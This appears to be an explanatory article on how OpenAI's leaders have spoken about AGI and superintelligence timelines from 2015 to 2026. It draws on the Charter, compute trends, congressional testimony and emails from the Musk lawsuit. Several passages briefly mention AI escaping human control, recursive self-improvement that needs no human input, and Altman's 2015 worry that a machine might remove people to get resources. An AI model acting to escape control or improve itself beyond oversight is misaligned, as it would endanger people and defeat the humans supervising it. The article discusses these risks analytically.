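# OpenAI leaders' public statements on when AGI and superintelligence will arrive, 2015 to 2026

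## Who speaks for OpenAI, and what AGI and superintelligence mean in its statements

Leaders of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, have talked publicly about the arrival of human-level AI since they announced the organisation on 11 December 2015. In the launch text, OpenAI (2015) wrote that it was "hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach". Greg Brockman, who co-wrote that text and was the company's president by September 2026, ended a press briefing that month on a new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026).

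AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means very roughly a machine that can do most of what people can do. How much Brockman's two remarks differ depends on what AGI means and on what kind of claim he was making in the second.

### The speakers

Sam Altman is the best known of OpenAI's leaders. He and Elon Musk were co-chairs when it launched as a non-profit laboratory. By March 2019, when OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm with a cap on returns, Altman was chief executive. He has held the post since, apart from a few days in November 2023 when the board removed him. His statements reach investors as well as the public, and OpenAI said in the 2019 announcement that it would need billions of dollars. That is one reason to compare his predicted dates with those of OpenAI's scientists, though the scientists also have a financial interest, since the 2019 arrangement gave employees a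 share in the returns.

Brockman was chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe before taking the same job at OpenAI. An organisation chart from July showed him formally reporting to Altman and spending most of his time writing code (Palazzolo, 2026). A month later, Altman's deputy and several other executives had left, and a source told Axios that Brockman was "a founder in founder mode", busy at every level of the company (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). Brockman, who spoke at the September briefing, therefore had more say in the company than the chart suggests.

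Musk spoke for OpenAI only until February 2018. OpenAI (2018) said at the time that he was leaving the board to avoid a future conflict of interest, because his car company, Tesla, was doing more AI work. Years later OpenAI, by then Musk's opponent in court, gave a less friendly account, in which he had demanded majority equity and absolute control and the others had refused. Musk started a competing company, xAI, in 2023, so anything he has said since then about OpenAI's progress comes from a rival.

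Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's research director at the launch and the other author of the launch text. He was chief scientist by 2019 and, according to Fortune (2024), a key player in Altman's removal. He left on 14 May 2024, and OpenAI (2024) named Jakub Pachocki as his successor the same day. Pachocki had been leading research there since 2017 and had run the development of GPT-4. Mark Chen, another long-serving researcher, became chief research officer in March 2025, according to OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025).

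An essay on OpenAI's website may give its author's views rather than the company's. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) writes as OpenAI's head of strategic futures but opens with a note that the views are his own.

### What counts as AGI

OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in April 2018 (The Next Web, 2018). The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

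Under this definition, a system qualifies as AGI by its results. It doesn't have to be conscious, learn as people do, or have a particular design. Brockman still reasons this way. When the interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026) suggested that real AGI would have to keep learning after training, Brockman replied that whether a system stores memories in its own network or in a file of notes was a detail. What mattered to him was whether it could learn from its user and adapt.

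The word "most" is ambiguous because work can be counted in different ways. In an economy of a hundred workers, forty desk workers might earn 60 per cent of all wages and sixty manual workers the rest. A system that outperformed every desk worker but no manual worker would do most of the work measured by wages, but a minority of it measured by jobs. Counting hours or separate tasks could give other answers.

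Which work counts as "economically valuable" changes as machines take over tasks. Once a machine does a task for pennies, people soon pay only pennies for it, and the task no longer counts toward the work at which the machine must outperform humans. A reader can fix this by using the mix of jobs that existed in 2018 or on the day of the claim, but the Charter doesn't specify either. It is also unclear whether "outperform humans" means beating the average worker or the best one, and whether cost matters.

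The Charter's 2018 definition neither includes nor excludes physical work such as plumbing and nursing, although OpenAI was doing robotics research when it wrote the Charter. This now matters in practice because the case for Astra rested largely on its use of browsers, spreadsheets and desktop software. Anyone who holds that Astra meets the definition therefore has to hold either that computer work makes up most valuable work or that physical work does not count.

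The Charter also sets no test for AGI and does not specify who decides whether a system qualifies. Fried reported that at the September briefing, Brockman gave AGI's arrival as his personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. OpenAI has a benchmark for economically valuable work, GDPval, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) pointed out that the company left it out of the launch materials. The most relevant number was therefore missing, though its omission is not evidence that Astra would have scored badly. Brockman told Stratechery that the founders had once expected a point that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

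Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. That seems a fair description of the September briefing, given how loosely Brockman used the word. It is less fair to the Charter, where the term needs some meaning because a serious promise depends on it. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

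OpenAI has also used other criteria. Its 2015 launch announcement anticipated AI that would "reach human performance on virtually every intellectual task". This covers virtually every task, while the Charter's definition covers most, but it requires AI only to match humans rather than outperform them, so a system could meet either criterion and fail the other. By 2024, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, on OpenAI's website, gave a third version, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work.

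The Charter's 2018 definition of AGI is still the best one to hold the company to. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) notes that Altman's new statement of principles that year dealt less with AGI and more with present-day problems. But when Brockman made his announcement in September, *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) used the Charter's definition to explain what the company was claiming.

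### Superintelligence, self-improvement and takeoff

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans, well beyond AGI. OpenAI has never given a threshold for it. In November, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets. The missing threshold matters more now because such limits need a scale for measuring superintelligence.

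The usual account of how AI would get from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. AI research consists of having ideas, writing code, running experiments on large numbers of chips and interpreting the results. A system that takes over some of those steps helps its developers build a better successor, or build one sooner, and the successor can take over more of them. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) describes RSI as needing no human input. Altman calls this extreme case "full RSI". In milder versions, people still choose the questions and check the answers.

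Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Its speed depends on how long each generation of AI takes to build the next. If the first generation built by AI takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total never passes 24 months, however many generations follow. No real process could keep halving for long, but the example shows what people mean by a fast takeoff. If every generation instead takes 12 months, because nobody can speed up the chip factories or the experiments, ten generations take ten years, or longer if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Two people can therefore agree that AGI will come in 2027 and still disagree by a decade or more about when superintelligence will arrive.

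Altman also talks of "the singularity", an older and less precise term. Sanders defines it as a hypothetical turning point at which AI advances so rapidly that it escapes human control and comprehension, and adds that it has no agreed measurable threshold. Nobody can therefore show that Altman's claims about its timing are wrong. In July 2026 ABC News ran the headline *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), and in December Altman said on a podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity".

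### What would make a statement wrong

Even when the terms are defined, statements about timing differ in how much they commit the speaker to. A forecast commits the speaker to an expectation about what will happen by some date. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* forecasts that within a few years, the speed of progress will depend above all on AI systems that do AI research. This would be wrong if progress then still depended mainly on human researchers or the supply of chips. But "a few years" sets no exact deadline, so a critic would have to wait until more time had passed than the phrase could reasonably mean.

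"Could" is much weaker. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence and wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. Someone could honestly write that whether they put the chance at 5 per cent or 80. If the decade ends without superintelligence, the statement will still not have been false. A critic could argue only that the chance was negligible when OpenAI wrote it. The company's actions are better evidence of how seriously it took the possibility, and it gave the new team a four-year deadline.

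A target does not state how likely success is, though its date can make it look like a forecast. In October 2025 Altman announced the goal of having a true automated AI researcher, a system able to deliver larger research projects on its own, by March 2028. He said at the time that the company might fail. If no such system exists in April 2028, OpenAI will have missed its target, but Altman will not have made a false prediction. A target is misleading only if the people who set it privately think it hopeless.

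In January 2025 Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood the term. This does not imply a date, because a company can know how to build something and still lack the resources to do it. The claim would be wrong if the methods of early 2025 stalled, even with more computing power and ordinary engineering, and AGI turned out to need a new idea. In practice this would be hard to settle, because laboratories change their methods all the time and somebody would have to decide which changes counted as ordinary engineering.

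A declaration that AGI is already here can be checked immediately. TechRepublic quoted Brockman as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there". By the Charter's definition, that was false if no system in September 2026 outperformed people at most economically valuable work, which a good enough survey of occupations could have checked that month. But Brockman was less definite in the Stratechery interview, which he recorded before the launch. He said the model that crosses most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra, or the next one. AGI may therefore not have arrived yet, which makes his declaration partly a forecast over a very short period.

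The phrase readers most easily misread is "within ten years", which sets an upper bound and does not mean "ten years away". Altman, Brockman and Sutskever used it in their May 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, about AI systems that would exceed expert skill in most domains. The full ten years run from the date of the post, so the bound is May 2033. It is wrong only if no such systems have arrived by then, and arrival in 2025 would fit it as well as arrival in 2032. The bound gives little indication of the most likely year, since someone who is 90 per cent sure of arrival by 2033 may think 2027 the most likely.

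The starting date of a prediction can also be uncertain. In *An Alien Mind*, published in September 2026, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves in our lifetime". This is useful evidence of what he believed, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction recorded in 2023 because he published it three years later, after much of the progress had happened.

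Hedges also affect how a forecast can be judged. In May 2023 the three founders wrote that such systems were "conceivable" within ten years. If none existed by May 2033, that would not strictly refute them, though it would count against the judgement behind the post. The Charter's trigger is more exact because it gives a better-than-even probability and a two-year deadline. One miss would not refute it either, since things with a 55 per cent chance often fail to happen. It takes a run of such statements to show whether a forecaster is any good.

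## 2015 to 2018 in public: an organisation that declined to give a date

In early 2015, some months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote about when machines might overtake people. He was then president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, and he put two posts called "Machine intelligence" on his personal blog. In a third post, *Technology predictions*, he then collected famously bad forecasts about flight, X-rays and the atom bomb. The last forecast on his list was from 2015, that superhuman machine intelligence was "prima facie ridiculous", which he attributed to "many otherwise smart people".

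Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. In his view, the machine might remove people without hating them, because it needed some resource they were using, much as people wash bacteria off their hands.

He was less sure about timing. In the first post he called it "extremely hard" to give a timeframe, and thought it difficult to hold a strong opinion on whether such machines were ten or a hundred years away. In the second he wrote that they were "probably still decades away". The two remarks are consistent if he thought decades most likely but ten years possible. One reason for his uncertainty was that software able to improve itself might progress slowly for a long time and then "go vertical". Another was that nobody understood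 human intelligence well enough to tell how close machines were to it: "We could be completely off track, or we could be one algorithm away."

In a footnote, Altman told readers they could make their own guess by taking the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between its neurons), assuming that each neuron fires five times a second, and working out when computers could simulate that. He gave no total, but his figures imply 500 trillion signals a second. If each signal counts as one operation, that is half a petaflop per second, where a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations. Algorithms for image captioning and game playing had done better than he expected. He considered unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from data that nobody has labelled, the weak point and thought it was probably critical.

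### The launch and "The Merge"

In its launch announcement in December 2015, OpenAI gave the field's "surprising history" as its reason for not predicting a date. People had once expected that a machine able to play chess would reveal how to build human-level intelligence, but the machines that succeeded searched through a huge number of moves, a method of little use for anything else. Deep learning, which researchers had explored for decades, then rather suddenly began to produce the best results in image recognition, speech recognition and translation. Progress had fallen short of expectations in one case and exceeded them in the other, which is a fair reason to doubt predictions of both early and late dates.

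The founders apparently didn't expect to need much money soon. Their backers had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend "only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years". The founders' emails to one another became public only later, through Musk's lawsuit.

By December 2017, Altman was putting more weight on computing power. He wrote in his essay *The Merge* that the most surprising thing he had learned at OpenAI was how closely breakthroughs in AI tracked increases in computing power. He also described what people in Silicon Valley guessed about the year in which humans and machines would merge, or in which AI or a genetically enhanced species would surpass humans. "Most guesses seem to be between 2025 and 2075", he wrote. He was reporting this range, not offering it as his own forecast.

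That is a fifty-year range for several different events. Altman himself said only that the merge would probably happen "sooner than most people think", without giving a year. He also thought it had already begun, since phones and social media feeds were steering what people did and felt. A process already under way with no defined end is hard to date, so the essay is better evidence of his growing interest in hardware than of his timeline.

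### A promise that depends on seeing AGI coming

OpenAI wrote in its Charter of April 2018 that "the timeline to AGI remains uncertain", but the Charter also included a promise that depended on timing. OpenAI would help a safety-conscious rival if that rival would probably succeed within two years. It made this promise because it feared that a race in the late stages of development would leave no time for safety precautions. It planned to settle the details case by case.

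Keeping this promise requires some warning that AGI is near, because OpenAI would have to judge, up to two years ahead, that a rival was more likely than not to build it. This is compatible with the statement that the timeline is uncertain, just as a forecaster who can't say in January whether a hurricane will hit Florida in September may still see one coming three days ahead. But it is hard to reconcile with Altman's 2015 remark that AI might be one algorithm away. If the last step were a single unexpected idea, a rival's chances might rise from slim to near certain within weeks, leaving OpenAI little time to act on the promise.

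The judgement would also depend on what outsiders could see. Most laboratories still published their research in 2018, which helped. But in the same Charter, OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its own publishing, and a rival with similar concerns would become harder to assess just as it got close. The Charter's example of a trigger also refers to a chance of success, which need not mean success before anyone else. If OpenAI and another laboratory each had a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI would have to decide whether the other was really ahead.

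### The case from computing power

A month after the Charter, OpenAI published *AI and compute* (2018), the evidence its leaders would cite for the rest of the year. It estimated how much computation had gone into training well-known AI systems since 2012, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for a day, or about 10<sup>20</sup> operations. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that Sutskever helped build, took about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, took about 1,860, roughly 320,000 times as much. OpenAI rounded this to "more than 300,000x".

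A 300,000-fold increase is a little over 18 doublings. Spread over about 62 months, or just over five years, that is one doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, compute grows about 11-fold a year. OpenAI took Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, to mean one doubling every two years, which would have given only a sevenfold increase over the whole period.

AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves slightly different numbers from the first version of the post, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and a twelvefold increase under a Moore's law doubling time of 18 months. The correction slightly sharpens the contrast with Moore's law but doesn't change the argument.

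According to OpenAI, most of the growth in training compute came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them, while faster chips contributed less. Between 2012 and 2014, most systems were trained on one to eight graphics processors. In the next two years, the large ones used ten to a hundred.

Brockman, then chief technology officer, took these figures to Congress on 26 June 2018. His written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, included a section headed "Why AGI could be developed sooner than commonly expected". He described AI as the product of data, compute and algorithms, and argued that the first two were becoming less of an obstacle. Data had previously meant examples that people labelled by hand, but a language model could now learn from ordinary books (7,000, by his spoken account), and OpenAI's system for the video game Dota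 2 made its own data by playing 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. This partly filled the gap in unsupervised learning that Altman had pointed to in 2015.

Brockman expected substantial increases in compute every year for at least the next five. OpenAI was tracking more than 45 start-ups that were building AI chips, most of them using proven technology. In the hearing, whose transcript the U.S. House of Representatives published, he compared the growth in compute to a phone battery that lasted a day in 2012. By the time of the hearing it would last 800 years, and five years later it would last 100 million years. His arithmetic was sound, since 300,000 days is about 820 years, and five more years at the same pace would allow 17 further doublings, a factor of more than 100,000. His claim that the first increase took six years was slightly imprecise, because six full years at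 that pace would have multiplied compute more than a million times.

Brockman claimed very little about the third obstacle, algorithms. Nobody knew whether existing methods would be enough with more compute and some near-term improvements, or whether AGI would need a breakthrough, so he wrote that it was "unwise to be too confident in either direction". He told the committee, "we can't confidently rule it out". Showing that two of the three obstacles are shrinking supports that conclusion, but it isn't enough to estimate a probability, because the forecast still depends on the third.

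He had been just as careful in an interview published the day before. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018), the interviewer asked how far away human-level intelligence was, and he replied that the framing of the question "isn't quite right". He said that OpenAI's ideas so far had been simple and that nobody had yet reached their limits, so nobody knew where they would break down. "We're in a bit of a fog", he said. At the hearing he added that the fog would last for the next five years, as long as the hardware kept growing. He also doubted that OpenAI could do much to change the timeline. He said the company looked at the trends and worked out what would be possible when, and that governments should first measure progress.

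Sutskever, the research director, was bolder in a lecture at MIT on 1 February 2018. He argued that self-play, in which copies of a system compete with one another, turns compute into data, since more computing power yields more games to learn from. According to a later digest of the lecture, *Ilya Sutskever*, he extended his argument beyond games. Apes and crows have very different brains, yet both evolved complex thinking, perhaps because both had complicated social lives. A society of artificial agents that had to negotiate, cooperate and compete might therefore develop general intelligence too. If so, and if progress was as fast as in Dota, their abilities could rise rapidly.

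This was openly speculative and depended on a series of conditions. Sutskever's answer to an audience member has held up better. The questioner said that language models were still very bad and asked what research was most promising. According to the digest, which may not have his exact words, Sutskever said that simply training bigger and deeper models would bring surprising results. OpenAI went on to do roughly that.

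He made the general case most strongly at the AI Frontiers Conference in November, where he said OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility". Synced's *OpenAI Founder* (2018) lists his evidence. The error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, had fallen from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.1 per cent in 2016. The best score for translating English into French, on a scale that measures overlap with human translations, had risen from 37 to 45 in four years. Machines were beating professionals at Go and Dota 2, and could generate convincing pictures. These results give his case some support, because they show one family of methods working in many fields. They are much weaker evidence of progress in reasoning and abstraction, which Synced listed among the problems still open.

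### Objections and replies

At the June hearing Brockman sat beside Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. Persons testified that general AI was "unlikely to be fully achieved for decades if at all". Congressman Daniel Lipinski asked the two men why they disagreed. Brockman cited the compute figures and added that they didn't mean AGI would come soon. According to the House transcript, Persons replied that the problems were extremely complex, and that imitating human intelligence was harder still when nobody had properly defined it. Those are reasons to doubt that AGI was near, but they don't show that it was decades away. Brockman's claim was easier to defend because it was much weaker.

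Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, argued more specifically that deep learning was unlikely to produce AGI on its own. Synced quotes his view that it was "one tool among many". If he was right, more compute would improve the abilities systems already had but not add the ones they lacked. OpenAI had conceded part of this in its own analysis, writing that massive compute "sometimes just exposes the shortcomings of our current algorithms", but it also said that more compute led fairly predictably to better performance within many existing fields.

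The graph alone can't settle the matter, because it covers systems built for different tasks, from an image classifier to a Go program, and so doesn't show how much each doubling of compute improves performance on any one task. Some important advances also used little compute. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the version of the analysis on OpenAI's website, lists several in an appendix. One is the transformer, the 2017 design that later language models are built on, which used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about one twenty-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero used.

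Others accepted that compute mattered but doubted that anyone could keep paying for it. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing tenfold a year, while the price of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of these runs was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, a company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment could sustain the trend for about four years, and a government willing to spend $200 billion, or 1 per cent of American GDP, could sustain it for five or six. Much cheaper specialised chips might add three or four years. Carey therefore called Brockman's five-year expectation "a bold prediction".

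OpenAI had anticipated the point. It argued that absolute limits were "far away" because the hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. But growth of tenfold a year would reach even a distant limit quickly, so Carey's argument was stronger here. Growth did slow, and a later count that ran to mid-2021 put the doubling time since 2012 at 6.2 months, though a different choice of systems may explain part of the difference from OpenAI's figure.

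Carey also explained why a short-lived trend could still matter. By a mid-range estimate, simulating a brain takes 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, so simulating eighteen years of childhood would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days. That was about 3,500 times the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero, or twelve more doublings, which the trend would reach within three and a half years, before it became unaffordable. A system with that much compute might learn as widely as an eighteen-year-old if its algorithm were as efficient as the brain's and its data and built-in knowledge were similar.

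The argument depends mostly on these conditions, and estimates of the brain's computing power differ enormously. By Altman's rough 2015 estimate, eighteen years of brain activity amount to only about 3,300 petaflop/s-days, less than twice what was used for AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go. If the low estimates are right, compute was already no longer the main thing missing.

Garfinkel replied in December 2018 with *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, pointing out that the same data could be a reason to expect powerful systems later. Someone who had credited the progress since 2012 mostly to new algorithms, and then learned that it had taken 300,000 times as much compute, should give the algorithms less credit and expect progress to slow once compute could no longer grow so fast. This is a good argument against treating the graph as straightforward evidence for short timelines. It is weaker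 against Brockman's actual claim, because even if progress slowed in the mid-2020s, AGI could have arrived before then.

### From "hard to predict" to "can't rule it out"

In 2015 OpenAI called human-level AI "hard to predict", which is compatible with almost any belief about the following decade, including that the chance was close to zero. By 2018 Brockman and Sutskever were saying that AGI soon couldn't be ruled out and should be taken seriously, which implies they thought the chance was more than negligible. Neither gave a probability in these statements or defined "soon". Brockman's five years referred to the growth of hardware, and Synced reports no year from Sutskever.

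In 2015, OpenAI's leaders gave their uncertainty about when AGI would arrive as a reason to set up a laboratory that would be ready whenever it came. By 2018 they were giving it as a reason for Congress to start measuring progress and for other researchers to start preventing the risks. Sutskever was still uncertain in 2019, when he said in an interview, Voices in AI's *Episode 85*, that "no one knows how long it's going to take", and that it might be tens of years.

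## 2015 to 2018 in private: what the Musk v. OpenAI documents show

OpenAI's founders declined to give a date for AGI in public, but they wrote to one another about when it might come, sometimes with numbers. Their messages are public because Musk sued the company in 2024. OpenAI (2024) released a few emails that March in its own defence. Musk's lawyers put many more into a court filing in November, which The Verge's *Inside Elon Musk’s messy breakup with OpenAI* (2024) covered, and OpenAI answered with a longer selection in December. In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages, including partial depositions, according to Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. The pages also included passages from Brockman's private journal, which Swift (2026), in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, expected to hurt the company. More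 exhibits and live testimony followed at the trial in April and May. On 18 May, a nine-person advisory jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Both sides chose passages that helped their case. Musk wanted to show that his co-founders had deceived him about profit, and OpenAI wanted to show that everyone knew AGI would cost billions. Neither was trying to document timelines, so remarks about timing are mostly incidental. That makes them more believable, but a founder's clearest estimate may be in an email that nobody had a reason to publish. Several of the published emails also have long redactions.

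### 2015 and 2016: "we lack key ideas"

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In the email, reprinted in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Altman gave no date, and his argument was about who would develop AI first. The name suggests hurry, since the original Manhattan Project took about three years to build an atom bomb, but his argument is compatible with his blog post of the same year, in which he thought superhuman machines were probably decades away.

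The first plans were small. In June 2015, Altman proposed starting with seven to ten people, whose mission would be to "create the first general AI", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*. He and Brockman meant to raise $100 million. That budget is sensible if AGI is far off or mainly needs a few good ideas, but strange if it needs enormous computers soon.

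Musk sounded more urgent. In November 2015 he explained his involvement by calling AI "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat". On 19 February 2016 he wrote that the chance of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent in two to three years, though it might not pass 50. No other founder in these emails came as close to giving a probability with a deadline. He didn't define a deep mind, and he may have raised the figure on purpose, since he thought it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". No such machine had appeared by February 2019, but a chance between 10 and 50 per cent had made that the more likely outcome anyway.

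Sutskever disagreed with Musk the same morning. Musk had been surprised that researchers were taking so long to work out how machines could form concepts. Sutskever replied that this was only one of several unsolved problems. Machines also had to learn without labelled data, carry what they learned from one task to another, and keep learning over their lifetimes, and they were "doing pretty badly with language right now". He concluded that "we can't build AI today because we lack key ideas". He said computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell. He thought big clusters of machines were worth having but mattered less than the people who produced the ideas.

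A month earlier he had told Musk that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was right for the short term and possibly the medium term, so he apparently didn't expect OpenAI to be close within a year or two.

### The compute argument of July 2017

By the summer of 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind about clusters, largely because of the video game Dota 2. Brockman testified at the trial that Pachocki had trained the first Dota bot on 16 processor cores, and that every week the team doubled the cores and the bot became twice as good. "We kept increasing the scale, thinking this would peter out, but it never did", he said (Lopatto and Lawler, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). He was speaking almost nine years later, and OpenAI's defence was that it had needed a lot of money, but an update that Sutskever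 sent to Musk on 12 June 2017 supports his account. Sutskever wrote that every Dota experiment was using more than 1,000 cores and that the laboratory needed ten times as many graphics processors (GPUs) within one or two months.

In that update Sutskever also said that a big cluster used to let a company run many experiments at once but couldn't make one large experiment run fast, so a university group could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to link hundreds of processors, he said, and could run an experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. He attributed 95 per cent of progress to running big experiments quickly.

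On 12 July he turned this into a forecast in an email to Musk and Brockman titled "The business of building AGI". The header names him as the sender, and OpenAI also attributes the email to him. He wrote "we" throughout, so he may have been speaking for Brockman too.

He began by saying that people consider AI hard because clever people failed at it for decades. In his view, the previous five years had shown that neural networks, one of the oldest and simplest ideas in the field, had been right all along and had only needed fast enough computers.

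He then observed that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. He thought the reason was human psychology. If an experiment takes longer, researchers can't keep everything in their heads and improve on it. If it takes less time, they make the model bigger. Training compute is the speed of the machines multiplied by the training time, so if the time always ends up near a week, the speed determines how much compute a breakthrough can use. Anything that needs more has to wait for faster machines. That is what he meant when he wrote that hardware "defines the surface of potential AI breakthroughs".

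Sutskever also expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four to five years, because neural networks can do many calculations at once and companies were building chips to exploit this. After four years, hardware would be 10,000 times faster. A ten-hour overnight run would then do as much computing as the same number of 2017 machines could do in eleven years, or as much as 400 to 600 of the week-long runs behind earlier breakthroughs. He thought that "in as little as four years" there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI, given the right algorithm". He expected researchers to find that algorithm within another two to four years by using that much compute to experiment in a simulation where many agents compete. The hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

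Sutskever didn't add up the years, but four years plus another two to four gives a date between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Since he wrote "in as little as", these are early dates, not his best guess.

The argument makes a fairly strong case that AGI requires fast computers, but predicting a date from it also requires assuming that the right algorithm will be found soon after those computers exist. Sutskever admitted that several key ideas were still missing. Nobody knew how to teach a system to count, then to multiply, and then to use both in word problems. Nobody knew how to make a system curious, or get it to look for underlying causes as a scientist does, or to apply familiar concepts in unfamiliar situations. He had described some of these gaps to Musk in 2016, but he was now more confident that enough large experiments would fill them.

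His evidence for this was that history "indicates that the right algorithms will be found". But a history of breakthroughs leaves out the problems on which extra compute brought no progress. Sutskever compared AI to physics, where he thought a big enough particle accelerator would quickly reveal how the universe works. Physicists built a much bigger accelerator and used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012, but they still don't know what dark matter is.

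The tenfold yearly speed-up was also doubtful. According to OpenAI's public analysis in 2018, most of it had to come from buying more chips. Compute doubled every 6.2 months from 2012 to mid-2021, according to a later estimate. At that rate, it grows about 200-fold in four years and takes nearly seven years to grow 10,000-fold. Using this slower rate in Sutskever's argument moves his early dates from 2023–2025 to 2026–2028. The dates are therefore very sensitive to the growth rate, for which he had little evidence.

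### How the forecasts turned out

Sutskever also named four things that should happen within three years, by July 2020. Robotics "should be completely solved", AI should prove a long-standing unproven theorem, AI should consistently win programming competitions, and there should be convincing chatbots, though none that could pass the Turing test (in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation).

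The forecast about chatbots was roughly right. In June 2020 OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3, a language model that could hold a plausible conversation for a while but would not fool a careful judge. The other three forecasts were wrong. AI systems proved open theorems and beat the best human programmers about five years later than predicted, and robotics remains unsolved. On 20 July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's robot hand would solve a Rubik's cube that September. It did so in October 2019, though it often dropped the cube.

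The one success was in language, the field Sutskever had singled out as weak in 2016. Competing agents, which he expected to produce AGI, contributed little to it.

His shorter forecasts were just as uneven. In June he predicted that OpenAI would solve one-on-one Dota within a month. It took two, and on 11 August the bot beat the world's best players. But in the July email he promised to "completely solve the problem of adversarial examples by the end of August". Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network, and researchers were still struggling with them years later. He forecast well when more compute was already known to help, but poorly when progress required new ideas, as the last two to four years of his AGI timeline did.

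Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, effectively conceded in May 2026 that the early dates had passed without AGI. Lopatto and Lawler reported that he told the court the company was 80 per cent of the way to AGI. He said its models were "smart and capable" but "not fully connected to the world". The percentage doesn't give a date, since the remaining 20 per cent could take a month or a decade.

The cost estimate was probably too low as well. Altman testified that OpenAI has raised about $175 billion. That figure overstates the error, because the money also pays for staff and for the computers that run ChatGPT, while the 2017 estimate covered only the hardware needed to build AGI.

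### Autumn 2017: who would control AGI

If AGI might come within a decade, it mattered who would own the company that built it. On 21 July 2017 Brockman sent Musk a three-stage plan under which OpenAI would remain a non-profit until the end of the year, become a for-profit company with its own hardware in 2018, and eventually turn into a government project. He wrote "when: ??" beside the last stage.

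The founders then negotiated over the for-profit company. On 28 August, Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, wrote down what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. They would let Musk control the company for the first two or three years, but insisted on a firm agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. This probably means they didn't expect AGI within three years but thought it might come soon enough afterwards for the time limit on Musk's control to matter.

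On 20 September 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. The proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and they would not accept it. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. According to Brockman's notes, Musk later put his share of OpenAI's cash donations at 70 per cent, so they were risking a large part of its funding over who would control AGI. This suggests they did not think AGI was impossible or a century away.

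But they also admitted in this email that they had "not been seriously considering the implications of success" because it had seemed "so hubristic". They compared themselves to AI experts who neglect safety because they "don't really believe that they'll build AGI". Ten weeks earlier, Sutskever had sent Musk an argument for a real chance of AGI within a few years. He may well have found the argument convincing without yet acting as though it were true.

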